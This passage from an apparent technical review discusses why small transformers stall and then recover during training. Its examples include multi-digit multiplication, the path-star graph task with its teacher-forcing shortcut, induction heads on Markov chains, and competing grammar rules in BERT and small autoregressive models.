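Other small transformers get stuck in a similar way and then recover. Gopalani and Hu (*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, 2025) trained one- and two-layer transformers on several tasks, with new examples at every step. During the plateau, the networks had often solved the easy part of the task. In a permutation task, they wrote the right numbers in the wrong order. When adding numbers of up to four digits with the units first, they got the leading digit of the sum right, which comes last, as $c_7$ does in multiplication. These partial solutions are right at some positions in an answer, whereas the carry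 rule is nearly right at all of them.

In the task examined in most detail, the network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then writes the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. It soon learned to copy the first number, but the loss barely fell for about the next 100 steps. During that time, the network tended to write the same number over and over, and its internal vectors at different positions became almost parallel. Then the loss dropped suddenly and the network solved the whole task.

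The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually while the loss was still flat, so the network was making progress before the drop. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten during training shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. The plateau disappeared when Gopalani and Hu started a network with the attention weights and embeddings from a trained one. Copying only the embeddings, or only the small network that follows attention, made little difference. The plateau was therefore long because the network was slow to learn where to attend.

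Attention may be the obstacle in multiplication too, since the running-sum target that solved the problem acts directly on the output of attention heads. But each answer in the neighbouring-pairs task needs at most two input numbers, which one layer can fetch, while the middle digits of a product require two layers to divide up ten or more partial products. Gopalani and Hu do not establish why attention is slow to learn even in the simpler tasks. Bai and colleagues did not track attention during ordinary training, so it isn't known whether their network was making hidden progress when training stopped.

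### Spaces between the digits

In a plain-language account of the work, the University of Chicago describes the network as trapped no matter how long it trains or how large it is. Earlier and later results show that this claim is too strong.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications, written with the leading digit first. They gave it no written intermediate steps and no extra training target. Without spaces between digits, the model got 1% of products right, and the middle digits had not improved after 200,000 training steps. With a space token between neighbouring digits, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The networks learned the outermost digits first and worked inwards, learning the middle digits, $c_3$ and $c_4$, last.

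Spaces carry no information about the numbers, and a network can easily learn to predict them. If the loss includes them, the middle digits make up a smaller part of the average. The network learned these digits anyway, which is further evidence that averaging was not the main obstacle.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because each one gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit. Without spaces, the same vector has to represent one digit and predict another. Spaces also give the network more positions to compute with, and they may make it easier to line up columns. Tests with spaces only in the factors or only in the answer could help separate these explanations. Extra positions aren't always enough, because the ordinary network of Bai and colleagues had separators before the answer and still failed.

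In the network with spaces, the vector at each space encodes the carry into the next digit as an angle on a ring. Satariyan and colleagues paired problems that had different carries into column 3 but, in nearly all cases, the same sum of partial products in that column. After the fifth of the six layers, they copied the vector at the space before $c_3$ from one problem to the other, which changed the digit to match the new carry in 84% of cases. The vector may hold the running sum instead of the carry, since this test can't distinguish the two when the partial products have the same sum.

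The remaining errors were almost always off by one, which is what happens if the carry is one too high or too low. So this network ended up with something close to an approximately correct mechanism, but only after leaving the plateau. The researchers trained the version without spaces only once, which weakens the comparison.

Larger models have also done well without spaces or written steps. In the results that Deng and colleagues collected for four-digit factors, GPT-2 Small reached 29% with ordinary training, while MathGLM reached 80% with 100 million parameters, 90% with 500 million and 95% with two billion. The models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the only reason for the differences in accuracy. Bai and colleagues cite the 95% as a sign that scaling does not help, but it is far above 1%. Their own failure was with small networks trained from scratch on one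 format for a limited time.

### Is the difficulty in the layout?

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that researchers have misdiagnosed the problem. It claims that multiplication needs information from distant positions only because researchers write the numbers in a line and have a transformer compute each digit in a fixed number of layers. Long multiplication on paper uses only neighbouring digits at each step.

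To demonstrate this, Wei laid out two binary numbers as a grid, with the partial product $a_ib_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where they are added and carries pass to the next row. Each update depends only on a cell and its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned the update rule from numbers of two to six bits. By applying the rule repeatedly, the network got every tested product right, including products of 4,096-bit numbers.

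The experiment shows how simple the rule is, but the network had much more help than an ordinary transformer gets. The grid already contains all the partial products, so the network doesn't have to learn which digits to multiply. It also trains on single correct steps of the algorithm, starting from random intermediate states. Like the running-sum target, this gives the network the correct result for each stage of the calculation. The experiment used only binary numbers, where digit products are 0 or 1. Decimal digit products range up to 81, and Wei concedes that they may need a more elaborate encoding.

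Changing the layout was not enough for a transformer. Wei trained several on the same grids and single steps, and they learned to predict each step perfectly but failed completely when they had to apply the steps repeatedly on grids larger than those in training. The effect of adding spaces between digits is better evidence that layout matters, because the spaces left the task and the kind of network unchanged and supplied no intermediate results.

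Changes to training can also help. Wei cites *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), which raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9%. Its transformers still read the numbers in a line, but they had more layers, wrote the answer's digits in reverse order, and trained on shorter problems before longer ones, with a better balance of easy and hard cases.

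## Finding a path in a star-shaped graph

The format of the training examples, which made a difference in multiplication, matters even more in a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to expose a weakness of next-token prediction. In the path-star task, the model reads a description of a graph in which several arms leave one start node. It also reads the name of a target node, which is the last node on one of the arms, and it has to write out that arm from the start to the target. Here is a graph with two arms of five nodes, counting the start:

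```
        31 → 4  → 58 → 22
      ↗
    7
      ↘
        90 → 16 → 43 → 65   (target)
```

The node numbers are random. Instead of the drawing, the model receives a list of edges in random order, such as 4→58, 90→16, 7→31, 43→65, 58→22, 16→43, 7→90, 31→4, followed by the start node, 7, and the target node, 65. The correct answer is 7, 90, 16, 43, 65.

The only choice is at the first step, where the path could go to 31 or 90. The simplest way to decide is to work backwards from 65. The only edge to 65 comes from 43, the only edge to 43 comes from 16, and the only edge to 16 comes from 90. Three look-ups therefore determine the first step, but the model has to complete all of them before it writes 90.

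### How teacher forcing supplies a shortcut

Under teacher forcing, the input already includes 90 when the model predicts 16, so the model can find 16 from the one edge that leaves 90, without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his trainer. A mechanism much like an induction head can implement the cheat.

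The table shows what happens if a model uses this shortcut and guesses the first step. The start node is given, so the model has to predict four nodes.

| Node to predict | Last node in view | Edges leaving that node | Chance of being right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7 | 7→31, 7→90 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 16 | 90 | 90→16 | 100% | 0 |
| 43 | 16 | 16→43 | 100% | 0 |
| 65 | 43 | 43→65 | 100% | 0 |

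The model gets 87.5% of tokens right, and its average loss is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{4} \approx 0.173.$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan drew the node numbers from 100 possibilities. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 4.61, so the shortcut and the guess together remove 96% of that loss. When the model runs on its own output, however, only half of its paths are right. If it wrongly starts with 31, it follows that arm to 22 and gets all four nodes wrong. Its token accuracy on its own output therefore averages 50%, compared with 87.5% when it is given the correct preceding nodes.

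Longer arms lower the average loss without helping the model find the right path. With two arms of 20 nodes, the same model would get 97.4% of tokens right under teacher forcing and have an average loss of 0.036, but it would still get half of the paths wrong.

The carry rule for addition fails on a minority of sums, whereas here every training example contains the step that the shortcut cannot predict. With arms of five nodes, that step makes up a quarter of the loss terms. The look-up is always correct for the later nodes if the earlier ones are right. The difficulty therefore comes from how training presents the answer, not from rare exceptions in the data. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the shortcut would be available even with unlimited data.

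### The failure on new graphs

For each graph size, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same size. One was a 12-layer transformer with random starting weights, and another was GPT-2 Large, already trained on ordinary text. The third was Mamba, which reads tokens in order and updates an internal summary instead of using attention.

The models got 48.5% to 49.8% of new paths right on graphs with two arms, 19% to 20% with five arms, and 8% to 10% with ten. Choosing an arm at random would do about as well. Yet the models had fitted their training graphs of these sizes perfectly, so they must have memorised the first steps.

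To check that the models were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first node and let them continue. With up to ten arms, the models followed the chosen arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the target. The models also got at least 96% of paths right when they had to write them backwards, from the target to the start, because each step then takes a single look-up.

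Memorisation does not explain the failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) used two million graphs of two to five arms and reshuffled their edges on every pass through the data, but none of the 44 runs learned the task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gave eight-layer transformers new graphs throughout training, 100 million in all, and none of 40 runs succeeded, even on graphs with nine nodes. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also finds that an ordinary next-token model does no better than chance on new graphs with five arms.

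### Why the first step stays hard

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the failure in two stages. The model first learns the shortcut, which fits every node after the first step. Those nodes then produce almost no gradient, so the model has to learn the first step from the loss on that step alone.

The model could have learned part of the backward method from predicting the later nodes. Tracing back from 65 takes one look-up to find 43, two to find 16 and three to find 90. A model that predicted 43 and 16 in this way would already have most of what it needs for the first step. But the shortcut predicts them with near certainty, so the model gains little by learning another way. This is a form of gradient starvation, but it affects the later nodes, while the first step still has a loss of 0.693 and produces large gradients.

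Large gradients may not be enough, because the look-ups, like the parts of a parity rule, are useful only in combination. Suppose that each of the three look-ups could be done in ten ways, only one of them right. There are then $10^3$ combinations, and only one leads reliably to the right first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under assumptions of this kind the time to learn the first step grows exponentially with the length of the arm. However, they note that a learner that assumes all the look-ups are the same operation has only ten possibilities to try, however long the arm is.

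The first step is hard to learn even without the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node of the path. Its accuracy was 50.2% with two arms of five nodes and 18.9% with five such arms, about what guessing would give. Frydenlund got the same result with smaller transformers. This version of the task has no easy tokens to dilute the average loss and no shortcut to compete for the network's parameters, so neither dilution nor competition can be the main cause of the failure.

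Removing the later nodes also removes any training signal they could have provided, so this result is compatible with the two-stage explanation. A better test is to keep those nodes as training targets but prevent the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan did this by replacing all the revealed nodes with an uninformative token. GPT-2 Large then got at least 97.8% of new paths right on graphs with two, five or ten arms of five nodes. With five arms, it learned the later nodes first, as we would expect if it worked backwards from the target.

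But the change often made training too hard. GPT-2 Large failed completely with two arms of 20 nodes, and the 12-layer transformer succeeded only on the smallest graphs. Mamba never succeeded. The result shows that the shortcut can determine whether a model succeeds, at least for a pretrained model on small graphs.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund disputes that the shortcut alone causes the failure, because ordinary next-token training can succeed while the shortcut is still available. In one experiment, the target could be any node on the arm after the start, not only the last one. The model still had to write the whole arm under teacher forcing, so it could use the shortcut for every node after the first step. With arms of five nodes, 16 of 20 runs got more than 95% of paths right when the target was the last node.

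Frydenlund argues that this change helps because it supplies missing subtasks. In the example, if the target is 16 instead of 65, the model needs only one look-up to find 90. If the target is 43, it needs two. The training data therefore contain easier versions of the first step, and the model can learn the backward method one look-up at a time. In the original task, every target is equally far from the start, so the first step always requires the full chain.

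Several other changes supply subtasks in different ways:

- Hiding some of the revealed nodes means that the model sometimes has to predict 16 or 43 without seeing the node before it. It can do this by working back from the target.
- Mixing arms of different lengths includes graphs on which the first step takes fewer look-ups. When the lengths ranged from two to five nodes, all 20 runs succeeded on graphs from that range.
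- Adding side branches to the arm creates further choices closer to the target. Networks trained mainly on such graphs could then find paths in ordinary star-shaped ones.

The following table compares four kinds of training, leaving out cases where the shortcut is only partly available.

| Training | Can the model use the shortcut? | Does training include useful subtasks? | Result on small graphs |
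|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | yes | no | fails |
| First node only | no | no | fails |
| All revealed nodes hidden | no | yes | works for GPT-2 Large, rarely for models trained from scratch |
| Target anywhere on the arm | yes | yes | usually works |

These results support Frydenlund's explanation over the view that the shortcut and the backward method simply compete. The two mechanisms can coexist because they handle different tokens. The shortcut still does harm in the original task, because it makes predicting the later nodes a trivial subtask instead of a useful one. Bachmann and Nagarajan's two-stage explanation describes that task well, but preventing the shortcut is only one of several remedies.

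*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that next-token training begins to work on a tree where the model can no longer infer the next node just from the revealed ones, although predicting several tokens at once works better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports strong results on the path-star task from training a model to predict its own next internal state.

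### The order of the edges

Frydenlund goes further and argues that subtasks are necessary for learning the task, but one of his experiments counts against this. He kept the edges of each arm in order from the start outwards but mixed them with edges from the other arms. For example, 7→90 always came before 90→16, but 7→31 could come between them. Some networks then learned the task, although this change neither prevents the shortcut nor adds shorter problems.

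The order of the edges matters because each position in these transformers can use information only from earlier positions. When the edges of an arm are listed in order, a network can always link an edge to an earlier one. In a fully shuffled list, the edge to link to may come before or after, so the network has to learn two ways of passing information along the arm.

In his 2024 experiments, Frydenlund kept all the edges of an arm next to each other. Every run succeeded when the start and target were placed before the graph. That result is weaker evidence because keeping the edges together means the first node is always the same distance before the target in the list. As he later pointed out, a network can find the first node by counting back from the target without following any edges.

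Other details of the set-up matter too. When Frydenlund let the target be anywhere on the arm but otherwise returned to a setting close to the original, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, down from 16. That setting had a fixed set of training graphs, 100 possible node numbers, and the start and target placed after the graph. Another group had reported that the same change to the target failed. It may therefore take several runs with different random seeds to tell whether a change helps.

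### How success falls with graph size

None of these changes works well on large graphs. The table shows the share of runs, usually out of five, in which Frydenlund's networks got more than 95% of paths right. A dash means he reports no result.

| Change to training | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 5 nodes | 2 arms of 7 nodes | 5 arms of 7 nodes | 2 arms of 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
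| Edges of each arm in order | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Some revealed nodes hidden at random | 60% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Target anywhere on the arm | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% | – |
| Side branches added | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

With two arms of 12 nodes, no run succeeded with ordered edges or side branches. Limited training may explain part of this decline. Four of the five runs with ordered edges did better than chance at that size, so they had begun to learn the first step.

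Another experiment suggests that the hard part is following a chain of edges, not choosing between arms. Frydenlund had networks list the first and last node of every arm before giving the answer, so in the example they would pair 31 with 22 and 90 with 65. The networks learned to pick out the first nodes but usually could not match them to the correct last nodes, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Once a network has written 90, it has no choices left and only needs to follow the edges to 65. The task becomes easy if the network writes the whole arm backwards before the answer, because each look-up is then a separate step.

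It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, without testing it, that a model trained on stories may learn to write endings that fit the preceding events without learning to plan those events in advance. Frydenlund expects the problem to be weaker in more complex tasks, because small changes made the star-graph task learnable. Text also contains problems of many lengths, which might provide the missing subtasks, but his experiments did not include text. His experiments used very small transformers, and the largest model in the original experiments was GPT-2 Large.

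### A graph stored in the weights

Next-token training can succeed on far larger graphs if the model memorises the graph instead of reading it in the prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues first reported this in October 2025, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026). They trained each model on one fixed graph with up to 10,000 arms. Some training examples taught the model individual edges, in both directions, and others gave it the last node of an arm and asked for the whole path. The path examples covered 75% of the arms, and the test used the rest. The model had seen every edge on the test arms, but never a complete path along one.

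Transformers and Mamba models predicted unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Choosing an arm at random on the largest graphs would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The shortcut was still available, because a model that has memorised the edges can look up which node follows each revealed one.

One possible explanation is that the models learned the shortcut more slowly in this version, leaving time for them to learn the backward method from the later nodes. Two results from Noroozizadeh and colleagues count against this. The models did not learn the nodes in order from last to first, as GPT-2 Large had without access to the revealed nodes. They could also learn the first step when the training loss covered only that step. In the original task, models trained this way could only guess the first step.

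The first step seems to be easier because of how the models store the graph. Each node has an embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the embeddings of the first and last nodes of an arm were close together after training, even on arms that were not in the path examples. A model can find the first step towards 65 by picking the neighbour of the start whose embedding is closest to that of 65. This replaces a chain of look-ups with a single comparison. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the models failed.

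The same arrangement appeared in models trained only on individual edges. After some further training on first steps alone, these models could predict the first step on unseen arms with high accuracy. Learning single edges had therefore prepared the models for a task that required combining them.

A model cannot use this method on a new graph in its prompt, because the node numbers are assigned at random each time and have no fixed relation to one another. On the large graphs, the model also succeeded only when trained on the reversed edges, which teach it each single step back towards the start. No examples taught it to join these steps into a path, but the original task does not teach even the single steps separately. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to find paths through next-token training despite the shortcut, but not that it can learn the original backward method this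 way.

It also gives some evidence against the idea that a network always keeps the solution that is easiest to find. In small networks with frozen embeddings, gradient descent could take just two steps to find a simple table of edges that fitted the training data. Networks with trainable embeddings developed the geometric arrangement, even though this took about 100 steps or more and a table would have fitted the edges equally well. These timings come from separate networks, and the fastest table required a learning rate too high for the arrangement to form, so they do not show a single network switching from one solution to the other. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the arrangement in a simpler model to a tendency of gradient descent to favour broad patterns in the graph, but why it prevails in transformers is still an open question.

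## Simple statistics learned first: Markov chains and grammar

Unlike the first step of a path in a star graph, the next word in a text usually has no single right answer. A model can only estimate how likely each continuation is, and an approximate mechanism may simply give a cruder estimate. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small task in which transformers move from a crude estimate to the best one during training.

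### Counting symbols and counting pairs

Edelman and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences that each came from their own Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With three symbols, nine probabilities define the chain, such as the probability that B follows A. They drew these probabilities at random for each sequence, so the transformer had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

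Suppose the sequence so far is A B C A B A B C C A B C A. One way to predict the next symbol is to count all the symbols. There are five As, four Bs and four Cs, so A gets a probability of 38% and the others get 31% each. A better way is to look at what followed A earlier, which was B all four times. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that symbol $j$ has followed symbol $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of times that any symbol has followed $i$, the best estimate is

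$$P(j \text{ follows } i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+3}.$$

This gives B a probability of 5/7, or 71%. Researchers call single symbols unigrams and pairs of neighbouring symbols bigrams.

An induction head can count pairs of adjacent symbols. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous position and stores the symbol there. The second layer then attends to positions whose stored symbol matches the current one, and averages the symbols at those positions.

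At first, the two-layer transformers gave all symbols about the same probability. They soon learned to count single symbols, and the loss stayed close to that strategy's level for a long time. Then it dropped suddenly as they switched to counting pairs. Edelman and colleagues identified these phases by comparing the transformers' predictions with those of each strategy, so the evidence that the approximate rule comes first doesn't depend on the shape of the loss curve. One-layer transformers never switched to counting pairs. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, larger transformers counted single symbols, then pairs, then triples.

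### Removing the simpler strategy

To see whether counting symbols delays learning to count pairs, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that symbol counts were useless. Each chain had two symbols, A and B, and A was about as likely to follow A as B was to follow B. Both symbols were therefore about equally common in the long run, but pairs were still informative because one chain might nearly always repeat the current symbol while another might nearly always alternate. Transformers trained on these chains learned to count pairs much sooner and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

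By a rough calculation for long sequences, counting pairs lowers the loss relative to guessing by 0.21 nats per symbol on the original data and 0.19 on the modified data, so its total benefit can't explain the difference. But on the original data, counting single symbols already lowers the loss by 0.13 nats, so counting pairs adds only 0.08. Edelman and colleagues conclude that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one.

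### Why the two layers have to align

Storing the previous symbol doesn't help until the second layer looks for matches, and matching helps little until the first layer stores the right symbol. Edelman and colleagues worked out the first gradient steps in a simplified model with two symbols. The first step pushes the second layer towards matching each symbol with itself, but it pushes the first layer mostly towards the current position, not the previous one. Using the current position amounts to counting symbols as long as the second layer treats all symbols alike. The previous position gets the strongest push only at the second step, when the second layer has begun to match symbols.

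On the data where counts are useless, the early preference for the current position largely disappears. But the simplified model spends little or no time counting single symbols during training, so it doesn't fully reproduce the plateau it is meant to explain.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain the plateau more directly in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. They prove that the gradient almost vanishes when a transformer counts single symbols, or any combination shorter than the data require. In the example above, B is more common than average after A and less common after B or C. A transformer that ignores the current symbol can only raise the probability of B after all three at once, so its better predictions after A are offset by worse ones after B and C.

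More generally, suppose that the model uses only the last few symbols $s$, and that a small change to any parameter would also affect its predictions in a way that depends only on $s$. If $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $g$ is the derivative of its logarithm with respect to the parameters, then

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle p_\theta - p(\cdot\mid s),\; g \big\rangle.$$

The error relative to the full history has dropped out, leaving only the error relative to the best prediction from $s$, which is zero once the simpler strategy is complete. In the earlier example of a heuristic that was right 95% of the time, the gradient still clearly favoured a finished exact feature. Here the exact mechanism doesn't exist yet, and no small change to a single part would reduce the loss.

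The proof applies to a simplified transformer in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. In an experiment with sequences of 32 symbols, where the next symbol depended on the previous two, the plateaus still matched the predicted strategies. At first, both attention heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly. Then both attended to the previous symbol, and finally one switched to the symbol before that.

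### How long the plateau lasts

With sequences of finite length, the plateau is not completely flat. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found two weak correlations in the data that guide the network towards an induction head. First, a chain is slightly more likely than usual to return to the symbol it was at two steps earlier, so attending to the previous position helps a little. Second, while the first layer still averages over all earlier symbols, the averages stored at positions holding a likely next symbol contain slightly more of the current symbol. The second layer therefore predicts a little better if it attends to positions whose averages match the current symbol.

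Let $\delta$ be the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous position, and $\beta$ the strength of matching in the second layer. For sequences of $N$ symbols, their approximate growth rates at the start of the plateau are

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad H_N = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N \approx \log N,$$

where $F$ and $I$ measure the two correlations. Once both quantities are large enough, they reinforce each other and the loss drops suddenly.

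The length of the plateau is therefore roughly proportional to $N/\log N$ if the network predicts only the last symbol. If it predicts every symbol, as language models do, the plateau is proportional to $2N/(\log N)^2$. Lengthening the sequences from 128 to 1,024 symbols would make the plateau about 5.6 times as long in the first case and 3.9 times in the second. The formulas assume plain gradient descent and a simple way of encoding position. Gibson and colleagues say that more sophisticated optimisers and encodings add effects their theory doesn't capture.

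To test the role of the first correlation, they also removed it by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence. As predicted, $\delta$ initially grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

This analysis suggests another possible cause for some of the faster learning in the experiment with useless counts. For two symbols, $F$ averages 1/6 on the original chains and about 1/3 on the modified ones, so the modified data also contain a stronger signal to attend to the previous position. A cleaner experiment would vary how informative the counts are while keeping the dependence between neighbouring symbols equally strong.

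### A race between two mechanisms

Gibson and colleagues also trained transformers on a fixed set of chains, which a network can memorise, like the urns in Wurgaft and colleagues' task. Transformers trained on fewer than about 94 chains went from counting symbols to recognising memorised chains, while those trained on more formed an induction head, at least for a time. Near the threshold, some runs formed one early and others still had none after 50,000 steps, though they differed only in random seed.

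Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two mechanisms' predictions, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. The gradient to each mechanism is then multiplied by its weight. Training also shifts the weights towards whichever mechanism currently predicts better, so a small early lead for one mechanism can leave the other with very little gradient.

To test this, they reduced the gradient to previous-position attention without changing what the network could compute. The number of chains needed for induction heads to form roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity, that number rose about tenfold. The first intervention is especially good evidence of competition because it changes only the speed of learning.

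However, this isn't evidence that an approximate rule blocks a better one, because memorising the chains eventually gives a lower training loss than counting pairs. The induction head is better only in that it also works on chains the network has never seen.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) looked for competing strategies in BERT models trained on Wikipedia and books. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so the results may not apply to autoregressive models, which predict each token from the preceding ones alone.

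During training, BERT develops attention heads that link words by their grammatical relations. When BERT fills in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "builds" and another to "ugly". These links appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, during a steep fall in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

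Chen and colleagues then added a loss term that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

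Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training made the model worse, so the model needs it for at least some of its grammatical ability. Brief suppression lowered the loss slightly. Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, because the loss dropped sharply early on, at about 6,000 steps, when syntactic attention was suppressed. They suggest that suppression encourages the model to use the whole text with less regard for how close each word is to the hidden one.

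The benefit of briefly suppressing syntactic attention is weak evidence that this attention does harm. The benefit was 0.02 nats, and Chen and colleagues chose to suppress the attention for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest test loss of the settings they tried. The benefit was no longer significant after longer training. At most, early syntactic attention delayed some of the improvement.

Longer suppression had a more lasting effect. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty only after the other strategy had developed, syntactic attention never rose sharply. Models did worst when the researchers removed the penalty while the other strategy was still developing. An early strategy can therefore keep a network from learning a useful one later, but here the researchers had to impose the order. In ordinary training, BERT acquired syntactic attention without difficulty.

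### Two rules for forming a question

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied competing grammar rules in small autoregressive transformers. The models turned statements into questions, such as changing "My unicorn does move" to "Does my unicorn move?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the correct, hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

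All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, so the loss on them favoured neither. But the models also had to copy statements, and these could contain centre-embedded clauses such as "who doesn't sing", which separate a subject from its verb. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when no statements had such clauses, but most runs did when all the copied statements had them. Every model answered ordinary test questions perfectly.

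The copied statements don't show how to form a question, so they can't teach the hierarchical rule the way direct counterexamples would. Qin and colleagues suggest that centre-embedded clauses make it useful to represent sentence structure. In simpler sentences, the words just before a verb are usually enough to predict it. If this is right, a model can learn a better mechanism for one kind of token because part of that mechanism lowers the loss on other tokens. The model could then learn the hierarchical rule even if getting questions right improves the average loss only slightly.

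Mixed data made training less predictable. Accuracy on questions where the linear and hierarchical rules disagree often rose and fell throughout training, even though accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. In the runs that settled, the models followed one of the two rules on essentially all the questions where they disagree. When the mixture contained some simpler statements, the random seed could determine which rule a model followed.

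The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded statements, models used the hierarchical rule only on structures they had seen. With five to 20, training was often unstable, and with at least 50, models reliably learned the general rule. But when only 1% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, making those more varied led models to settle on the linear rule.

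Earlier researchers had found that transformers can follow the linear rule for a long time before switching to the hierarchical one. Qin and colleagues attribute this to mixed data. When the data clearly favoured one rule, their models learned it without a gradual transition, so the approximate rule does not always come first. Their experiments also don't show that an early linear rule blocks the hierarchical one, because the helpful change was to the data rather than to what the model had already learned.

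### Strategies that share parts

Two strategies can also help each other if they share some parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found an example in two-layer transformers. Each input contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third to label, which was always another drawing of one of the first two characters.

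A look-up strategy finds the matching character in the input and copies its label. A memory strategy searches the input for the label that character had in earlier training examples and copies it. The transformers learned the look-up strategy first, but the memory strategy later replaced it. The second layer hardly changed during the switch. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous position began to attend to their own position instead.

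The look-up strategy was hard to learn when it was the only one that worked. Singh and colleagues tested this by assigning labels at random in every sequence, and training got stuck on a long plateau. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the second layer and output weights at values from a finished run on the original data. Weights from the middle of a run in which only the memory strategy worked also helped, but weights from the beginning or end of that run did not.

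They summarise these interactions in a simplified loss:

$$L = \left(\|a^*b^*c^* - abc\|^2 + \mu\right)\,\|d^*b^*c^* - dbc\|^2 + \alpha\,\|ad\|^2$$

Each letter is a vector, adjacent letters stand for tensor products, and stars mark the target values. The look-up strategy consists of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the memory strategy of $d$, $b$ and $c$. Learning the shared parts $b$ and $c$ for one strategy also helps the other, but the last term increases the loss when both $a$ and $d$ are kept. If $\mu > 0$, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero. In simulations, the look-up strategy develops first and then fades. It develops first because $a$ is shorter than $d$ and therefore faster to learn.

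The model predicts that the look-up strategy will last if it can achieve the same loss as the memory strategy. To make matching easier, Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for the third character and its match. The look-up strategy then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

This is good evidence that one strategy can help a competing one. Unexpectedly, parts of the slower memory strategy made the faster look-up strategy easier to learn. But once a network had fully learned the memory strategy, the look-up strategy no longer appeared when the training data allowed both. The experiments don't show that the look-up strategy helped the memory strategy, which even a one-layer transformer could learn.

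### Early rules as stepping stones

In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) study a task in which an early rule seems to become part of the full solution. Eight magic stones sit at the corners of a cube, and each potion turns a stone into one of its neighbours. The transformer sees what two of the three pairs of potions do and has to infer the effect of the third. Without the third pair, the cube splits into two unconnected halves, and the right answer is always in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone.

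The transformer first learned to answer with one of the eight stones, then with one of the starting stone's three neighbours. Only one of these neighbours is in the correct half, so choosing among the three at random gives the correct half a third of the time, compared with half the time for a random choice among all eight stones. Accuracy at choosing the correct half did fall for a while. Later, the transformer also learned to choose the correct half, and choosing a neighbour in that half gives the exact answer.

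The neighbour rule therefore worsened performance on one part of the task while supplying another part of the solution. Saha and colleagues could identify neighbours from numbers attached to the stones, and so could the transformer. Training without those numbers would help show whether the early rule speeds up learning or slows it down.

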